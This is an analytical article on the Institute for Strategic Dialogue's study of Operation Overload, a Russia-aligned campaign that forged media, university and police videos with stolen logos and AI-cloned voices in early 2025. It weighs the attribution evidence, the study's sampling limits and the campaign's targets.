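# Operation Overload in early 2025: the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysis of fake media, university and police videos

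## What ISD studied, and who is thought to be behind it

Operation Overload is an online influence campaign that makes fake news reports, forged headlines and doctored videos and passes them off as the work of real organisations, mostly news outlets, universities and police forces. The material attacks Ukraine and the governments that support it. On 6 May 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Stolen voices*, an analysis of the campaign's output from January to March that year. ISD collected 135 pieces of content and counted more than 80 organisations whose logos or manipulated voices appeared in them. It called the campaign "Russia-aligned", which means that the campaign serves the Russian state's aims but not necessarily that the state runs it.

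### One campaign, three names

The campaign has been active since at least September 2023. The earliest post in *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, dates from 5 September 2023. That post contained a fake Fox News report and a request that various media organisations verify the story.

Three groups of researchers then named the campaign separately. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous collective that tracks bots on X, found it in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. The research company CheckFirst was following the same material on Telegram and later learned that newsrooms were receiving it by email. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) gave the campaign its second name. Microsoft named it Storm-1679.

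ISD treats the three names as interchangeable, but CheckFirst regarded Matryoshka as the part visible on X of a larger operation that also used Telegram channels, websites and emails. The difference is somewhat relevant to ISD's figures because ISD collected its sample only on X.

In the version of the routine that VIGINUM documented, two or three accounts post a fabricated item within minutes of each other. About half an hour later, another two or three accounts start reposting it in replies to newsrooms, fact-checkers and public figures, asking them to check whether it is true. They continue for several hours, averaging one repost every 45 seconds. VIGINUM thought people were probably doing this by hand, because they made mistakes that software would be unlikely to make, such as pasting in another account's text or tagging the wrong person.

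By early 2025 the campaign also had an amplifier network of automated or bought accounts that mass-reposted and liked its content. ISD found that all interactions with the posts in its sample fell within a single minute, shortly after publication. The fabricated posts also carried tags meant to draw newsrooms into checking the claims.

### How ISD built its sample

ISD's analysts searched X for narratives and countries that Russian information operations commonly target, and recorded the Operation Overload content they found. ISD acknowledges that X removed some posts before the analysts could record them and that the searches missed others. The campaign also often posted the same videos on Telegram and Bluesky, where ISD did not count them. ISD therefore reports "at least" 135 pieces of content.

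The total is therefore a minimum, and its share of the campaign's actual output is unknown. About a fifth of the posts ISD recorded were no longer available on X by the time it published its analysis, so more than a few others may have disappeared before anyone saved them.

ISD's analysts looked for posts about the countries that Russian operations usually target, so they were less likely to find videos about unexpected countries and subjects. ISD's finding that the campaign concentrated on Germany, France and Ukraine is plausible on other grounds, but it partly reflects where ISD looked. The size of this effect is hard to judge because ISD does not list its search terms.

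ISD also does not explain in the first-quarter analysis how it attributed posts to Operation Overload rather than to a similar campaign. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) describes another Russian operation that posted AI-voiced videos under the branding of major news organisations, so a logo and a synthetic voice would not be enough to tell the two apart. The amplifier network might distinguish them, since Recorded Future saw almost no artificial boosting of Operation Undercut's posts.

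The closest thing to a published test is in an earlier ISD dispatch, *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election* (2025), which appeared on 13 February, ten days before Germany voted. It describes a network of at least 48 X accounts and more than 6,000 others that reposted their videos. ISD connected the network to Operation Overload cautiously, saying that it "shares traits" with the campaign. Both impersonated media organisations, universities and police, tagged newsrooms and researchers, posted videos with QR codes, and used AI to alter genuine footage.

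For the February dispatch, ISD followed a set of accounts from 1 November 2024 to 30 January 2025. The first-quarter analysis starts from pieces of content instead and covers January to March. Both dispatches cover January and describe fake terror warnings about the German election and videos with the logos of Deutsche Welle, the BBC and Sky News, so some of the same videos are probably in both. ISD does not say how many, so adding their figures together would risk counting the same material twice.

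### The AI Incident Database entry

ISD's findings also have an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems have caused harm or come close to it. The entry, *Incident 1060*, is dated 6 May 2025, the day ISD published. The editors note that they chose the publication date as an anchor and that individual posts had circulated earlier.

The entry's three sources are ISD's dispatch, a Washington Post article about ISD's findings, and a New York Times article on falsehoods about the US aid agency USAID. Only the dispatch is original research into the campaign's output as a whole. The two articles show that the findings attracted attention, but they should not count as independent confirmation of the figure of 135.

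The editors are more careful than ISD about the role of AI. They refer to "purported" AI-generated voiceovers and visual impersonations, while ISD states outright that the campaign used AI to clone voices. However, the database's automatic classification lists AI, rather than any person, as the main cause of the risk, which is odd because the campaign's operators chose the targets, wrote the claims and tagged the newsrooms.

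The editors list 14 parties as allegedly harmed. Some are groups that the campaign imitated or attacked: academics, journalists, news organisations, law enforcement agencies, fact-checkers, European politicians, Ukrainian refugees and USAID. Others are very broad, such as the general public, voters in Germany, and national security and intelligence stakeholders. "Western support for Ukraine", "epistemic integrity" and "democratic integrity" are not parties in the ordinary sense. For most of these groups, ISD describes risks but does not document harm, so the list is best read as a record of whom the content touched.

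The editors link the entry to several others. Incident 909, from December 2024, concerns deepfakes of academics. Incident 929 covers Russian campaigns around the 2025 German election. It groups Operation Overload with Doppelgänger, a campaign known for cloned news websites, and Storm-1516, a network that spreads fabricated scandals about politicians. Incident 1061 covers only the video about USAID and celebrities. Because these entries overlap, the number of incidents is not a reliable guide to the number of separate campaigns.

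The AI Incident Database's entries also differ on who was responsible. For Incident 1060, the editors name "Russian-aligned actors" among those who deployed the AI. For Incident 909, which concerns the same campaign, they make a much stronger claim by listing the deployer on the page *Russian entities linked to GRU*. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence agency.

### What "Russian" means here, and the evidence for it

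People who call Operation Overload Russian may mean that its content serves Russian aims, that Russian speakers make it, or that the Russian state orders it. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, and treating them as a single claim causes a good deal of confusion.

The content itself clearly serves Russian aims. Nearly a third of what ISD collected in early 2025 sought to weaken NATO countries' support for Ukraine, and much of the rest attacked politicians who back it. The pattern has continued. In *An old dog with no new tricks*, ISD's report on the campaign in summer 2026, Maristany de las Casas (2026) counted 269 posts against Germany's governing and mainstream parties ahead of the state and local elections that September. The posts did not attack the far-right AfD or the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want an end to EU sanctions on Russia. Still, sympathisers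 with no contact with Moscow could produce material with the same slant.

Telegram posts provide the first evidence that Russian speakers make the content. VIGINUM found that, with one exception, the fakes it examined on X had appeared earlier, usually by a few days, on Russian-language Telegram channels, often with Russian text that several channels had copied word for word. For example, a fake report in the style of the German magazine Der Spiegel went up on Telegram on the evening of 28 April 2024 and reached X around midday on 30 April. VIGINUM inferred that the content was originally meant for a Russian-speaking audience, and that the campaign's operators then reused it cheaply against Western targets.

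A mistake in the summer of 2026 points the same way. A Spanish-language post attacked candidates of Germany's Free Democratic Party, whose German initials are FDP, but called the party "SvDP". That abbreviation fits the party's Russian name, Svobodnaya Demokraticheskaya Partiya. Maristany de las Casas concludes that it is consistent with a text that was in Russian before it was translated into Spanish. This is good evidence about that post but weaker evidence about the 135 pieces from early 2025, which come from the same campaign but may not involve the same staff or translation software. The report also found that the operators post only from Monday to Friday, which suggests that they keep a regular working week but does not show which country they work in.

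Whether the Russian state orders the work is much harder to show, and the argument that it does usually relies on leaked documents. One of the Telegram channels that VIGINUM identified, @sheyhtamir1974, appears several times on the dashboards of an entity called "Centre S". The Washington Post published the dashboards in February 2024 and reported that the centre might have ties to Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves the president. This links the campaign's distribution network to an organisation that may be close to the state, but the channel might be listed because the centre ran it, paid for posts there, or was only monitoring it. VIGINUM also noted that administrators of such channels may take money for political posts, so a channel is weak evidence of who supplied any given item. It stated that no technical evidence yet tied the campaign to whoever had made the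 content.

Other researchers go further and name a company, the Social Design Agency in Moscow. In April 2026 hijacked Bluesky accounts began to spread the campaign's videos, and researchers at Clemson University attributed the activity to the agency, according to *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. An earlier Clemson report, *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), had documented the campaign's use of stolen identities on Bluesky in January and February 2025, the same months that ISD was covering on X. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of the company published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents.

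Meyer (2026) sets out the reasoning behind this attribution most plainly in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, an overview written with Julia Smirnova for the Berlin research centre CeMAS. The attribution rests mainly on overlaps in tactics and distribution networks with the agency's other work, above all Doppelgänger, and on the appearance of a Telegram channel in the "Centre S" leak. VIGINUM had already reported the leak evidence in 2024, so the Clemson and Swedish reports add less to VIGINUM's case than the number of institutions would suggest. Also in 2024, Recorded Future cited shared Telegram channels and social media accounts, and judged Operation Overload and Doppelgänger to be probably related but distinct.

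The evidence linking the agency to the Russian state is strong, but the evidence linking it to Operation Overload is weaker. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) describes the agency as tasked and funded directly by the Russian state, and announces sanctions on 49 of its employees. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between the agency's staff and the Presidential Administration. Both concentrate on Doppelgänger, however, and the British paper does not mention Operation Overload.

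Another line of argument points instead to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), reports that the Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation from open sources, found technical and thematic links between Storm-1516 and fake media campaigns resembling Operation Overload's. DW describes Storm-1516 as under the GRU's control, but the resemblance doesn't show that the GRU runs Operation Overload itself. The Gnida Project is also more cautious than DW about who controls Storm-1516. Its *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* traced the network's activities to an official in the Presidential Administration and called the GRU's exact role "not entirely clear".

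Two specialists quoted in the same DW article differed on Russia's role. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of ISD accepted that there were signs of Russian speakers behind some posts, but DW's account of the interview includes no definitive link to the Russian state. Smirnova, of CeMAS, said that "with a very high degree of probability, this is a Russian campaign", probably run by private companies acting on the state's behalf. Two days after publication, DW slightly revised Smirnova's statement and clarified its wording on who had attributed what to Russia.

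The two positions are closer than they sound, because Smirnova was giving a probability while the ISD analyst was applying a standard of proof. State direction can be very likely and still unproven, which seems the right conclusion from the published evidence. ISD's own wording has varied within that range. In May 2026, its *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* described the hijacking campaign as linked to the Social Design Agency, and in September Maristany de las Casas wrote of a Russian operation "aligned with the Kremlin".

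ISD's counts of logos, voices and countries in the 135 pieces of content would stand regardless of this dispute, whether the operators answered to a ministry, a contractor or nobody. The counts do depend on the posts belonging to one campaign, and the researchers who have studied that question are less independent of one another than they appear, because Antibot4Navalny helped the Clemson team with its investigation and supplied the archive that DW used. Governments are better placed to establish who pays for the campaign. Germany's domestic and foreign intelligence services have already attributed Storm-1516 to Russia, and in September 2026 Maristany de las Casas urged them to begin the same process for Operation Overload.

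## How the fakes borrowed logos, voices and faces

Operation Overload impersonated real organisations and people by presenting content as their work or words when they had not produced it. It used several methods, which differed in how much effort they took and how easily a viewer could expose them.

ISD found that most of the impersonating videos from early 2025 put a real news outlet's logo on false claims. One post used the Wall Street Journal's branding to spread false information about USAID funding, and another used Deutsche Welle's for false claims about immigrants in Germany. The logo may be the only part of such a video that comes from the outlet. A viewer who searches the outlet's website for the report will not find it.

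The campaign also forged still images. ISD recorded fake headlines from at least eight outlets, as well as false pictures of pro-Russian graffiti in the US and Europe, which did not impersonate anyone in particular. One picture showed a building in California with a painting of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, tearing apart the word "USAID". ISD thought it was meant to suggest grassroots opposition to Ukraine in the state.

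For other videos, the operators took what appears to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers from social media and added AI-generated speech to make the person seem to say something false or inflammatory. Such speech is a voice clone if it imitates the person's own voice. The face in these videos is usually real, although people often call them deepfakes, a word that suggests an AI-generated face. A viewer who checks a real face for signs of AI will find none. The person really did say the opening words. The AI-generated speech comes after them, usually while the speaker is off screen, so the operators do not have to match the lips to the new words. In its February 2025 dispatch, ISD described synthetic audio as a cheaper alternative to a believable deepfake video.

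One video can combine these methods. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos that put CNN's logo on footage of actors such as Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, who appear to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. According to Shalev's newsletter article *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (2026), the operators cloned the actors' voices. Because such videos impersonate both a broadcaster and a person, the shares that researchers report for each may overlap.

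### From a real clip to a cloned voice

Outside observers have to infer the method from the finished videos and, in some cases, the originals. The operators seem to start with a public video in which someone gives their name and employer. They keep the opening, then cut to stock footage or a photograph while a synthetic version of the person's voice continues. The videos are persuasive mainly because of the genuine opening. Viewers have just seen and heard a real person, so they have little reason to suspect that someone else's words have replaced the rest.

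The best-documented case comes from shortly before the period that ISD studied. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes an altered video of Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol. Hutton first talks about the study of folklore. Then a portrait of Ukrainian President Zelensky appears, and a clone of Hutton's voice calls him a vampire who feeds on the lives of citizens sent to fight. The original video was about folklore and vampires, which may be why the operators chose it, but it did not mention Zelensky or Ukraine.

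The university analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed that it used AI. Hutton also told the outlet that "the statements in this video concerning politics are not my own". Together with the original recording, this leaves little doubt that the video was faked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 909*, the investigation appeared on 13 December 2024, so the campaign was already using the method before the first quarter of 2025. Other videos in the series used academics from Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, the University of Cumbria and Sciences Po in Paris.

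A video from January 2025 did the same with a British police officer. The original, published by West Midlands Police, showed a special constable, a volunteer officer, discussing the work. Halfway through the altered version, a new voice warns that big terrorist attacks "are prepared in Germany during the early election" and says the force has passed the information to its German colleagues. The English is slightly unnatural, and a volunteer officer in the English Midlands is an unlikely source of intelligence about plots in Germany. ISD called the voice "likely AI-generated" but did not say how closely it resembled the constable's own, so it is only a reasonable guess that the voice was cloned.

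There is less evidence about the University of Virginia video. ISD reported an "apparent" use of deepfake technology to turn a Thanksgiving message from the university's president into an endorsement of the AfD, but it neither quoted the false words nor described the edit. The video might follow the same pattern as Hutton's, or the operators might have altered the picture as well. Either way, the original message had nothing to do with the German election.

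### What the counts include

ISD counted 81 organisations whose logos the operators used, or whose staff or other affiliates they impersonated, in the posts from early 2025. French, British and German organisations were the most common. The count is broad because a doctored clip of one professor is enough to include a whole university. The posts carried the logos of 28 media outlets. Deutsche Welle's appeared most often, in 15 videos, followed by those of the BBC, Sky News and the French magazine Le Point.

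In its key findings, ISD reports that three-quarters of the impersonated organisations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies. In the overview that follows, it reports that more than three-quarters of the content appeared to come from such organisations. Both statements may be true, but neither implies the other, because one organisation can be impersonated many times. Deutsche Welle, for example, is a single organisation but was impersonated in at least 15 pieces of content.

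Three-quarters of the 81 organisations is about 61. If the 28 outlets whose logos appeared are all the media organisations in the sample, more than 30 of those 61 are universities and law enforcement agencies. News outlets would then be only about a third of the 81 organisations, even though their logos appeared in most of the impersonating videos.

ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, published in July 2025, gave shares of posts instead, with media impersonation at 50% in the first quarter. It also reported that impersonation of individuals, such as journalists and academics, had fallen by 30 percentage points to 7%, which implies about 37% in the first quarter. Together the two categories make up about 87%, which is compatible with "more than three-quarters" of content, although ISD does not explain how it classified videos that used both a reporter's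 voice and an outlet's logo.

The 37% is also fairly consistent with ISD's original finding that roughly 40% of videos combined apparently real footage of a person with AI-generated audio. ISD does not state how many of the 135 pieces were videos, but 40% of 135 would be 54, so the findings about voices are based on a few dozen clips, perhaps around 50.

Within that group, the operators replicated academics' voices "roughly four times more than people from other sectors". Academics would account for about four in five of the voices if ISD means all the other sectors combined, or two in three if it means each sector separately and reporters and police were the only others. ISD suggests that the operators chose academics because viewers respect their expertise but do not know what they look or sound like. That is plausible, but the operators may also have chosen them because universities publish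 many videos of staff talking to a camera, often with a name and title at the start, and this method needs that kind of footage.

### How much depended on AI

ISD found that about 40% of the videos combined footage of a real person with AI-generated speech. The operators needed little more than a logo, some footage and editing software to make many of the others. The remaining 60% could still include AI-generated content, since ISD's 40% would not cover videos with a synthetic narrator who imitates nobody in particular.

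ISD said in February that its analysts identified AI-generated audio by examining the videos themselves and using specialised software. One clue was sound that became more robotic, usually once stock footage had replaced the speaker. The first-quarter analysis does not describe a method, though the analysts presumably worked in much the same way. Neither dispatch names the software or gives an error rate. The true share could be higher or lower than 40%, because analysts could miss a good clone or mistake a bad recording of a real person for one.

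Other researchers have described a larger role for AI, but they were counting something broader. CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit that tracks disinformation, collected nearly 600 fakes from September 2024 onwards, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. They called the material "often AI-generated or deceptively edited", a description that covers both synthetic speech and ordinary editing. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a repost of a WIRED article about the same research, reports that AI tools helped to make most of 587 pieces. Those tools can do much more than clone voices, so this does not contradict ISD's figure.

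The researchers also argued that free consumer tools let the operators turn one story into many pieces of content. This may explain AI's value to the campaign better than the realism of any single voice does. Anyone with editing software could already put a false caption on a video, but making many versions of the same claim took longer before these tools existed.

The operators soon impersonated far fewer individuals, which is a little surprising if cloning voices was so useful. In the second quarter of 2025, only 7% of posts impersonated individuals, while the share impersonating media organisations rose to 70%. The share of posts in English also rose, from 69% to 96%. ISD thought the operators were probably trying to make content faster and more simply. If so, a voice clone took less work than a convincing deepfake but more than copying a logo, because someone had to find a suitable clip,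 write words for that speaker and join the two.

ISD identified the campaign's accounts partly by their use of stolen logos and AI voiceovers. A sample chosen this way will tend to contain a lot of media impersonation, so the second-quarter figure of 70% may be somewhat high. ISD's use of voiceovers as a clue also suggests that synthetic speech remained common enough to help identify the campaign, even when few posts imitated a particular person.

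The operators also began to invent media staff. Between 26 May and 30 June 2025, ISD found more than 60 TikTok accounts linked to the campaign. More than half posed as employees of the broadcaster Euronews, and others as journalists at Reuters, Politico and France 24. Their profile pictures looked like professional headshots but appeared to be AI-generated.

Maristany de las Casas found that in the summer of 2026, about 40% of the videos in the campaign against Germany's governing and mainstream parties seemed to use AI voiceovers. This looks like a return to the level of early 2025, but the figure includes voices that only sounded like news presenters as well as imitations of real people, so the share of voice clones could have been much lower. The campaign also impersonated 31 media outlets, 20 of them German. Meyer and Smirnova, who documented 141 videos about the same elections, likewise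 describe mainly short clips with the logos of established media, along with some forged newspaper front pages.

Some of the 2026 clones imitated celebrities. The operators took clips from Cameo, a website where people pay celebrities to record personal messages, then cut to stock footage or still images while an imitation of the celebrity's voice delivered the false claims. This is essentially the Hutton method applied to celebrities. The operators also reused the manipulated videos. A video of the actor James Marsters first appeared in a campaign against sending weapons to Ukraine, and later in one that called for the division of Germany.

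ISD's explanation for the use of academics, that an obscure person's cloned voice is harder to detect, fits poorly with the use of film stars, whose voices millions of people have heard. Perhaps by 2026 the operators cared more about attention than about being believed. This is consistent with Maristany de las Casas's view that the campaign's extreme claims were designed to go viral.

Operation Overload was not unusual in using synthetic speech. According to a summary of an EU report carried by the Social Science Research Council, synthetic audio has moved from experiment to "routine deployment" in foreign influence operations generally. AI made it much easier to produce videos in which professors and police officers appeared to say things they had not said. But the campaign relied mainly on logos and could have continued without voice clones. In the second quarter of 2025 it used almost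 none. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists a human as the main cause in its entry on the fake academics but not in its entry on ISD's findings, although the method is the same.

### Harm to the people and organisations impersonated

ISD says that news outlets might lose the public's trust, and that police forces might find it harder to warn people about real threats if the public came to associate their logos with false information. Academics whose cloned voices praised terrorists, criticised vaccines or attacked politicians could face threats or trouble at work. ISD reasonably presents these harms as risks, but elsewhere it states as fact that the impersonation "erodes public confidence in institutions", without offering any measurement to support this.

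People whose voices were cloned have described small but concrete harms. Hutton had to disown political statements he had never made, and the University of Bristol had to analyse the video and issue its own statement.

The BBC's *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using AI* reports that a Russian-linked campaign also used the voice of an emergency medical adviser from Preston to spread fear before Poland's 2025 presidential election. The Independent's *999 call handler’s voice cloned by AI* identifies the adviser as Aaron and traces the voice to a North West Ambulance Service video about services over the Easter holidays. Aaron was shocked to learn of the fake and thought that friends and family would probably have believed it. The two reports are good evidence of how voice cloning affects the person cloned, but because neither names Operation Overload, they are weaker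 evidence of what this campaign did.

Aaron's account also suggests that the harm to little-known people is likely to come from viewers who know them. A call handler or a folklore scholar has no public reputation to lose, but a few colleagues, students, patients or relatives seeing the video could matter more to the victim than thousands of strangers seeing it.

A fake does more direct damage when it is about the organisation or person it impersonates. NewsGuard's *Russia’s Latest Target* says a "Kremlin-backed operation" used the name and logo of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, to claim that the company was firing staff and taking secret bribes from Moldovan officials. Shalev reports that fake clips from September 2026 showed Brandy Zadrozny, a journalist who had exposed Operation Overload, appearing to retract her reporting. These fakes attack the credibility of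 people who might debunk them, while those with Deutsche Welle's logo use it to make a claim about something else more credible.

It is still unclear whether the fakes have reduced public trust in the organisations they impersonated. ISD did not measure this in its first-quarter analysis, its February and July 2025 dispatches or its report on the 2026 German campaign. Researchers would need to ask people who had seen a fake, and similar people who had not, how much they trusted the real organisation, then compare the answers. Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect, because few real users engaged with most of the videos.

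## Which countries, audiences and newsrooms were targeted

Researchers who say that Operation Overload "targeted" a country may mean that its operators posted about that country, wanted people there to see the posts, or tagged newsrooms there. One post can involve a different country in each sense. In February 2024, for example, an account posted a fake film poster about Zelensky and attributed it to Deutsche Welle. CheckFirst found that a second account then sent the poster to more than 140 organisations, including a fact-checker in Bosnia.

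ISD reports that the campaign targeted ten countries in the first quarter of 2025. Six are EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Denmark), and the other four are Ukraine, the UK, the US and Canada. The operators posted in ten languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Ukrainian, Arabic, Turkish, Portuguese, Japanese and Indonesian. Danish, Italian and Polish are not among them, and the last five are not the main language of any targeted country. The ten countries are therefore best read as the subjects of the posts. ISD writes that three-quarters of the content was "aimed at audiences in Ukraine and EU member states", but it does not explain how it identified the intended audience.

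About a third of the videos were in French, and ISD later reported that 69% of the quarter's posts were in English. These figures can both be true because one is a share of videos and the other a share of posts, although they add up to more than 100% even before the eight other languages are counted. A post with an English caption and a French video could count towards both. Some posts also contained only images, so a third of the videos is less than a third of the posts. The operators may have written English captions for the journalists they tagged and left the videos in French for other viewers, but this is a guess.

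### Germany: English posts about a German election

Germany was the most frequent subject, largely because of its federal election on 23 February. In late January the operators began posting fake terror warnings attributed to Germany's foreign intelligence service (the BND), the CIA, MI6 and Israel's Mossad. The posts claimed that terrorists would attack polling stations and that German police were unprepared. One said voting was "not worth dying for" unless the vote was for the AfD. Others falsely accused politicians from the centre-right CDU and CSU of paedophilia and corruption.

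Terror warnings dominated, according to ISD's February dispatch. ISD counted 22 posts in January about threats to the election, ten videos attacking candidates, and seven posts about Ukrainian refugees or German aid to Ukraine. The supposed threats ranged from bombs to poisoned envelopes, and one video claimed that 68% of Germans were too afraid to leave the house on election day.

Such fear could lower turnout only among eligible voters, most of whom read German, but none of the network's posts were in German. Most were in English, with some in French, Arabic, Spanish and Japanese. The first-quarter analysis lists German among the campaign's languages, so the operators must have used it at least once, either after the February dispatch's data ended on 30 January or from accounts outside that network. Still, ISD found that most of the quarter's content about German politics was in other languages.

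ISD suggested that the operators may have wanted to damage trust abroad in German elections, reach people in Germany who read other languages, or keep fact-checkers busy. ISD's *Country Report* on foreign interference in the election, written with partner organisations, argues that they wrote mainly in English for an international audience, to skew media coverage abroad and discredit German institutions in advance.

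A foreign audience makes sense for the terror warnings, some of which told people not to travel to Germany, but less so for the attacks on candidates. ISD noted that some of the candidates, such as Michael Piazolo and Andreas Scheuer, are little known outside German-speaking countries. English-speaking readers would have no opinion of them to change, but fact-checkers would still have to look into the accusations.

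The same mismatch appeared in 2026. Maristany de las Casas found that only seven of 269 posts about that year's German state and local elections were in German, the same number as in Spanish. Most were in English, even though these elections were of less interest abroad than a federal one. The state of Saxony-Anhalt alone was the subject of 94 posts, most of which attacked particular candidates. Maristany de las Casas takes the use of English as a sign that the operators adapt their material very little. That may explain the choice better than any theory about the audience, since a single English version takes less work and can go to newsrooms anywhere.

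### France and Ukraine

France was the second most frequent subject, and the posts mentioned President Emmanuel Macron more often than any other politician, portraying him as unpopular and ineffective. Some called for his "physical removal" or reported assassination attempts that had not happened. Many of the videos were in French, so French viewers are a plausible audience.

Some of the attacks on France were less crude. AFP's *Pro-Russian disinformation makes its Bluesky debut* (2025) describes an altered video in which a law professor at Aix-Marseille University seems to link France's economic difficulties to mistakes in organising the Olympic Games. The caption blames sanctions against Russia. In the original, the professor reviews the department's year and does not mention the economy.

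Many posts about Ukraine were meant mainly for people elsewhere. ISD found that the operators routinely portrayed the Ukrainian government to European and American audiences as belligerent and corrupt. Nearly one-third of the content sought to weaken NATO countries' support for Ukraine, including fake quotes calling the country an "insidious provocateur" that was dragging Europe into a third world war. Other posts claimed that Ukrainian officials were fleeing abroad or buying mansions with foreign aid, and that refugees in the EU had committed arson, theft and cruelty to animals.

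ISD does not say whether it would count a false story about a Ukrainian refugee in Germany under Ukraine, Germany or both. The choice could affect both countries' positions in the ranking.

### How far ISD's searches shaped the ranking

ISD's searches favoured Russia's usual targets. CheckFirst's work provides a check on them because it relied partly on emails that newsrooms had received, whatever their subject. In 2024 CheckFirst named France, Germany, Italy and Ukraine as the main targets. Its 2025 update named Ukraine, France and Germany, and "most recently Poland and Moldova". ISD's top three are therefore unlikely to be prominent just because of its search terms.

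The change in Moldova's share of posts also suggests that ISD's searches did not simply return the usual countries. Russian operations often target Moldova, so ISD's analysts probably searched for it in early 2025, yet they found that the campaign barely mentioned it. Between April and June, more than a quarter of the posts they collected were about Moldova.

The order of the countries is less certain. ISD does not publish the number of posts about each one, so the size of Germany's lead over France is unknown. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda campaign*, a summary of VIGINUM's 2024 findings, describes France as a "prime target" of a campaign to discredit governments, media and others in more than 60 countries. Paris hosted the Olympics that year, and VIGINUM, as a French agency, has good reason to look closely at France. ISD saw only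 minimal efforts to influence Poland's 2025 election, while CheckFirst counted Poland among the campaign's latest priorities.

Any such ranking also dates quickly because the operators tend to follow elections. By November 2026 they had turned to Spain, which was due to vote on the 29th. According to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), they promoted Catalan secession and Spain's departure from the EU, and claimed that aid to Ukraine was ruining Europe's economies.

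### Different platforms, different audiences

ISD drew its sample from X, where the operators could tag newsrooms publicly. Telegram seems to have served another audience. ISD excluded it from its second-quarter study too, because the campaign's posts there often appeared to be for Russian speakers. In 2024, CheckFirst concluded that the campaign was mainly propaganda for Russians and only secondarily an attempt to deceive people in the West. The fakes also circulated on the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki and in Russian state media. If CheckFirst is right, ISD's figures leave out the operators' main audience.

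Bluesky had attracted many people who were unhappy with X. AFP examined about 50 of the campaign's posts there, most of them copied from X, and found the same appeals to media organisations to verify a claim. ISD and CheckFirst say the Bluesky accounts posed as media staff. Fecher, Warren and colleagues also documented stolen identities there in early 2025, including those of political candidates and university employees. Many moderately well-known people had X accounts but had not yet joined Bluesky, so nobody there was using their names.

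The operators started using TikTok in late May 2025, after the quarter covered by the analysis. ISD interpreted this as an attempt to reach people beyond the news-focused communities on the other platforms. The move is some of the better evidence that the operators wanted to reach ordinary viewers as well as journalists.

### Whether tagging wasted fact-checkers' time

ISD says that every post tagged researchers, media outlets or other institutions to distract them. The operators can make a fake quickly, but a fact-checker may have to find the original footage, contact the organisation whose logo was used and write up the result. If 20 newsrooms receive the same request, all of them may do this work instead of checking a more important falsehood.

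CheckFirst found in 2024 that the operators had used nearly 2,400 posts to contact the X accounts of more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries. More than 200 of the accounts belonged to fact-checking organisations, and the media and fact-checkers together made up nearly 70% of the total. These figures describe 2023 and early 2024, before ISD's sample begins. They also include some organisations that the operators did not choose, because a reply on X automatically tags every account named in the original post.

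CheckFirst recorded over 700 emails between September 2024 and its 2025 update. WIRED reported that the campaign had sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients, but this is probably an upper limit, since it is roughly the total if each of 240 recipients had received all 700.

There is much less evidence of how much time and how many resources fact-checkers spent on the fakes. CheckFirst set out to assess this, but it counted articles instead. For about 50 of the fakes, it found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets, or about five per fake. Some stories attracted dozens, so fact-checkers were duplicating one another's work. The count does not show how long the articles took or what the writers would otherwise have done.

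Individual organisations give mixed accounts of how much the operation disrupted their work. Debunk.org's *Operation “Overload”*, which analyses 120 emails sent to the Lithuanian organisation, describes a significant diversion of resources but gives no figure for hours or money. Even on the busiest days, Debunk.org received only four emails. Misbar, an Arabic fact-checking organisation, told The New Arab that its work was not "affected in any way". Its English account was among the 50 fact-checkers that the operators contacted most, yet it received only 13 requests in four and a half months. Misbar promised to look into three of them.

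*Operation Overload in SEE*, by the Southeast European fact-checking network SEE Check, describes emails about USAID like those in ISD's sample, which suggests that the report dates from early 2025. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted "every wasted minute", but the emails had not disrupted the newsroom's overall work. Faktograf in Croatia had taken the first few for genuine inquiries. By the time of the report, fact-checkers in the region had warned one another and learned to ignore the emails, and SEE Check concluded that the emails were affecting them considerably less.

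The campaign wasted some fact-checkers' time, especially at first, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The evidence from early 2025 suggests that experienced organisations lost little time. Newsrooms that had never heard of the campaign may have lost more, as Faktograf's Jordi Ilić warned, and they are also less likely to appear in reports about it.

### Debunks as publicity

The operators may have wanted fact-checkers to publish debunks, because an article that calls a video fake still shows the claim to people who would not otherwise have seen it. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the claims. The sender thanked the outlet and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". CheckFirst considered this proof that the operators wanted coverage, even if it was negative. The reply is suggestive,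 but it is a single message from one Gmail account, and someone posing as a concerned citizen might well have written the same thing.

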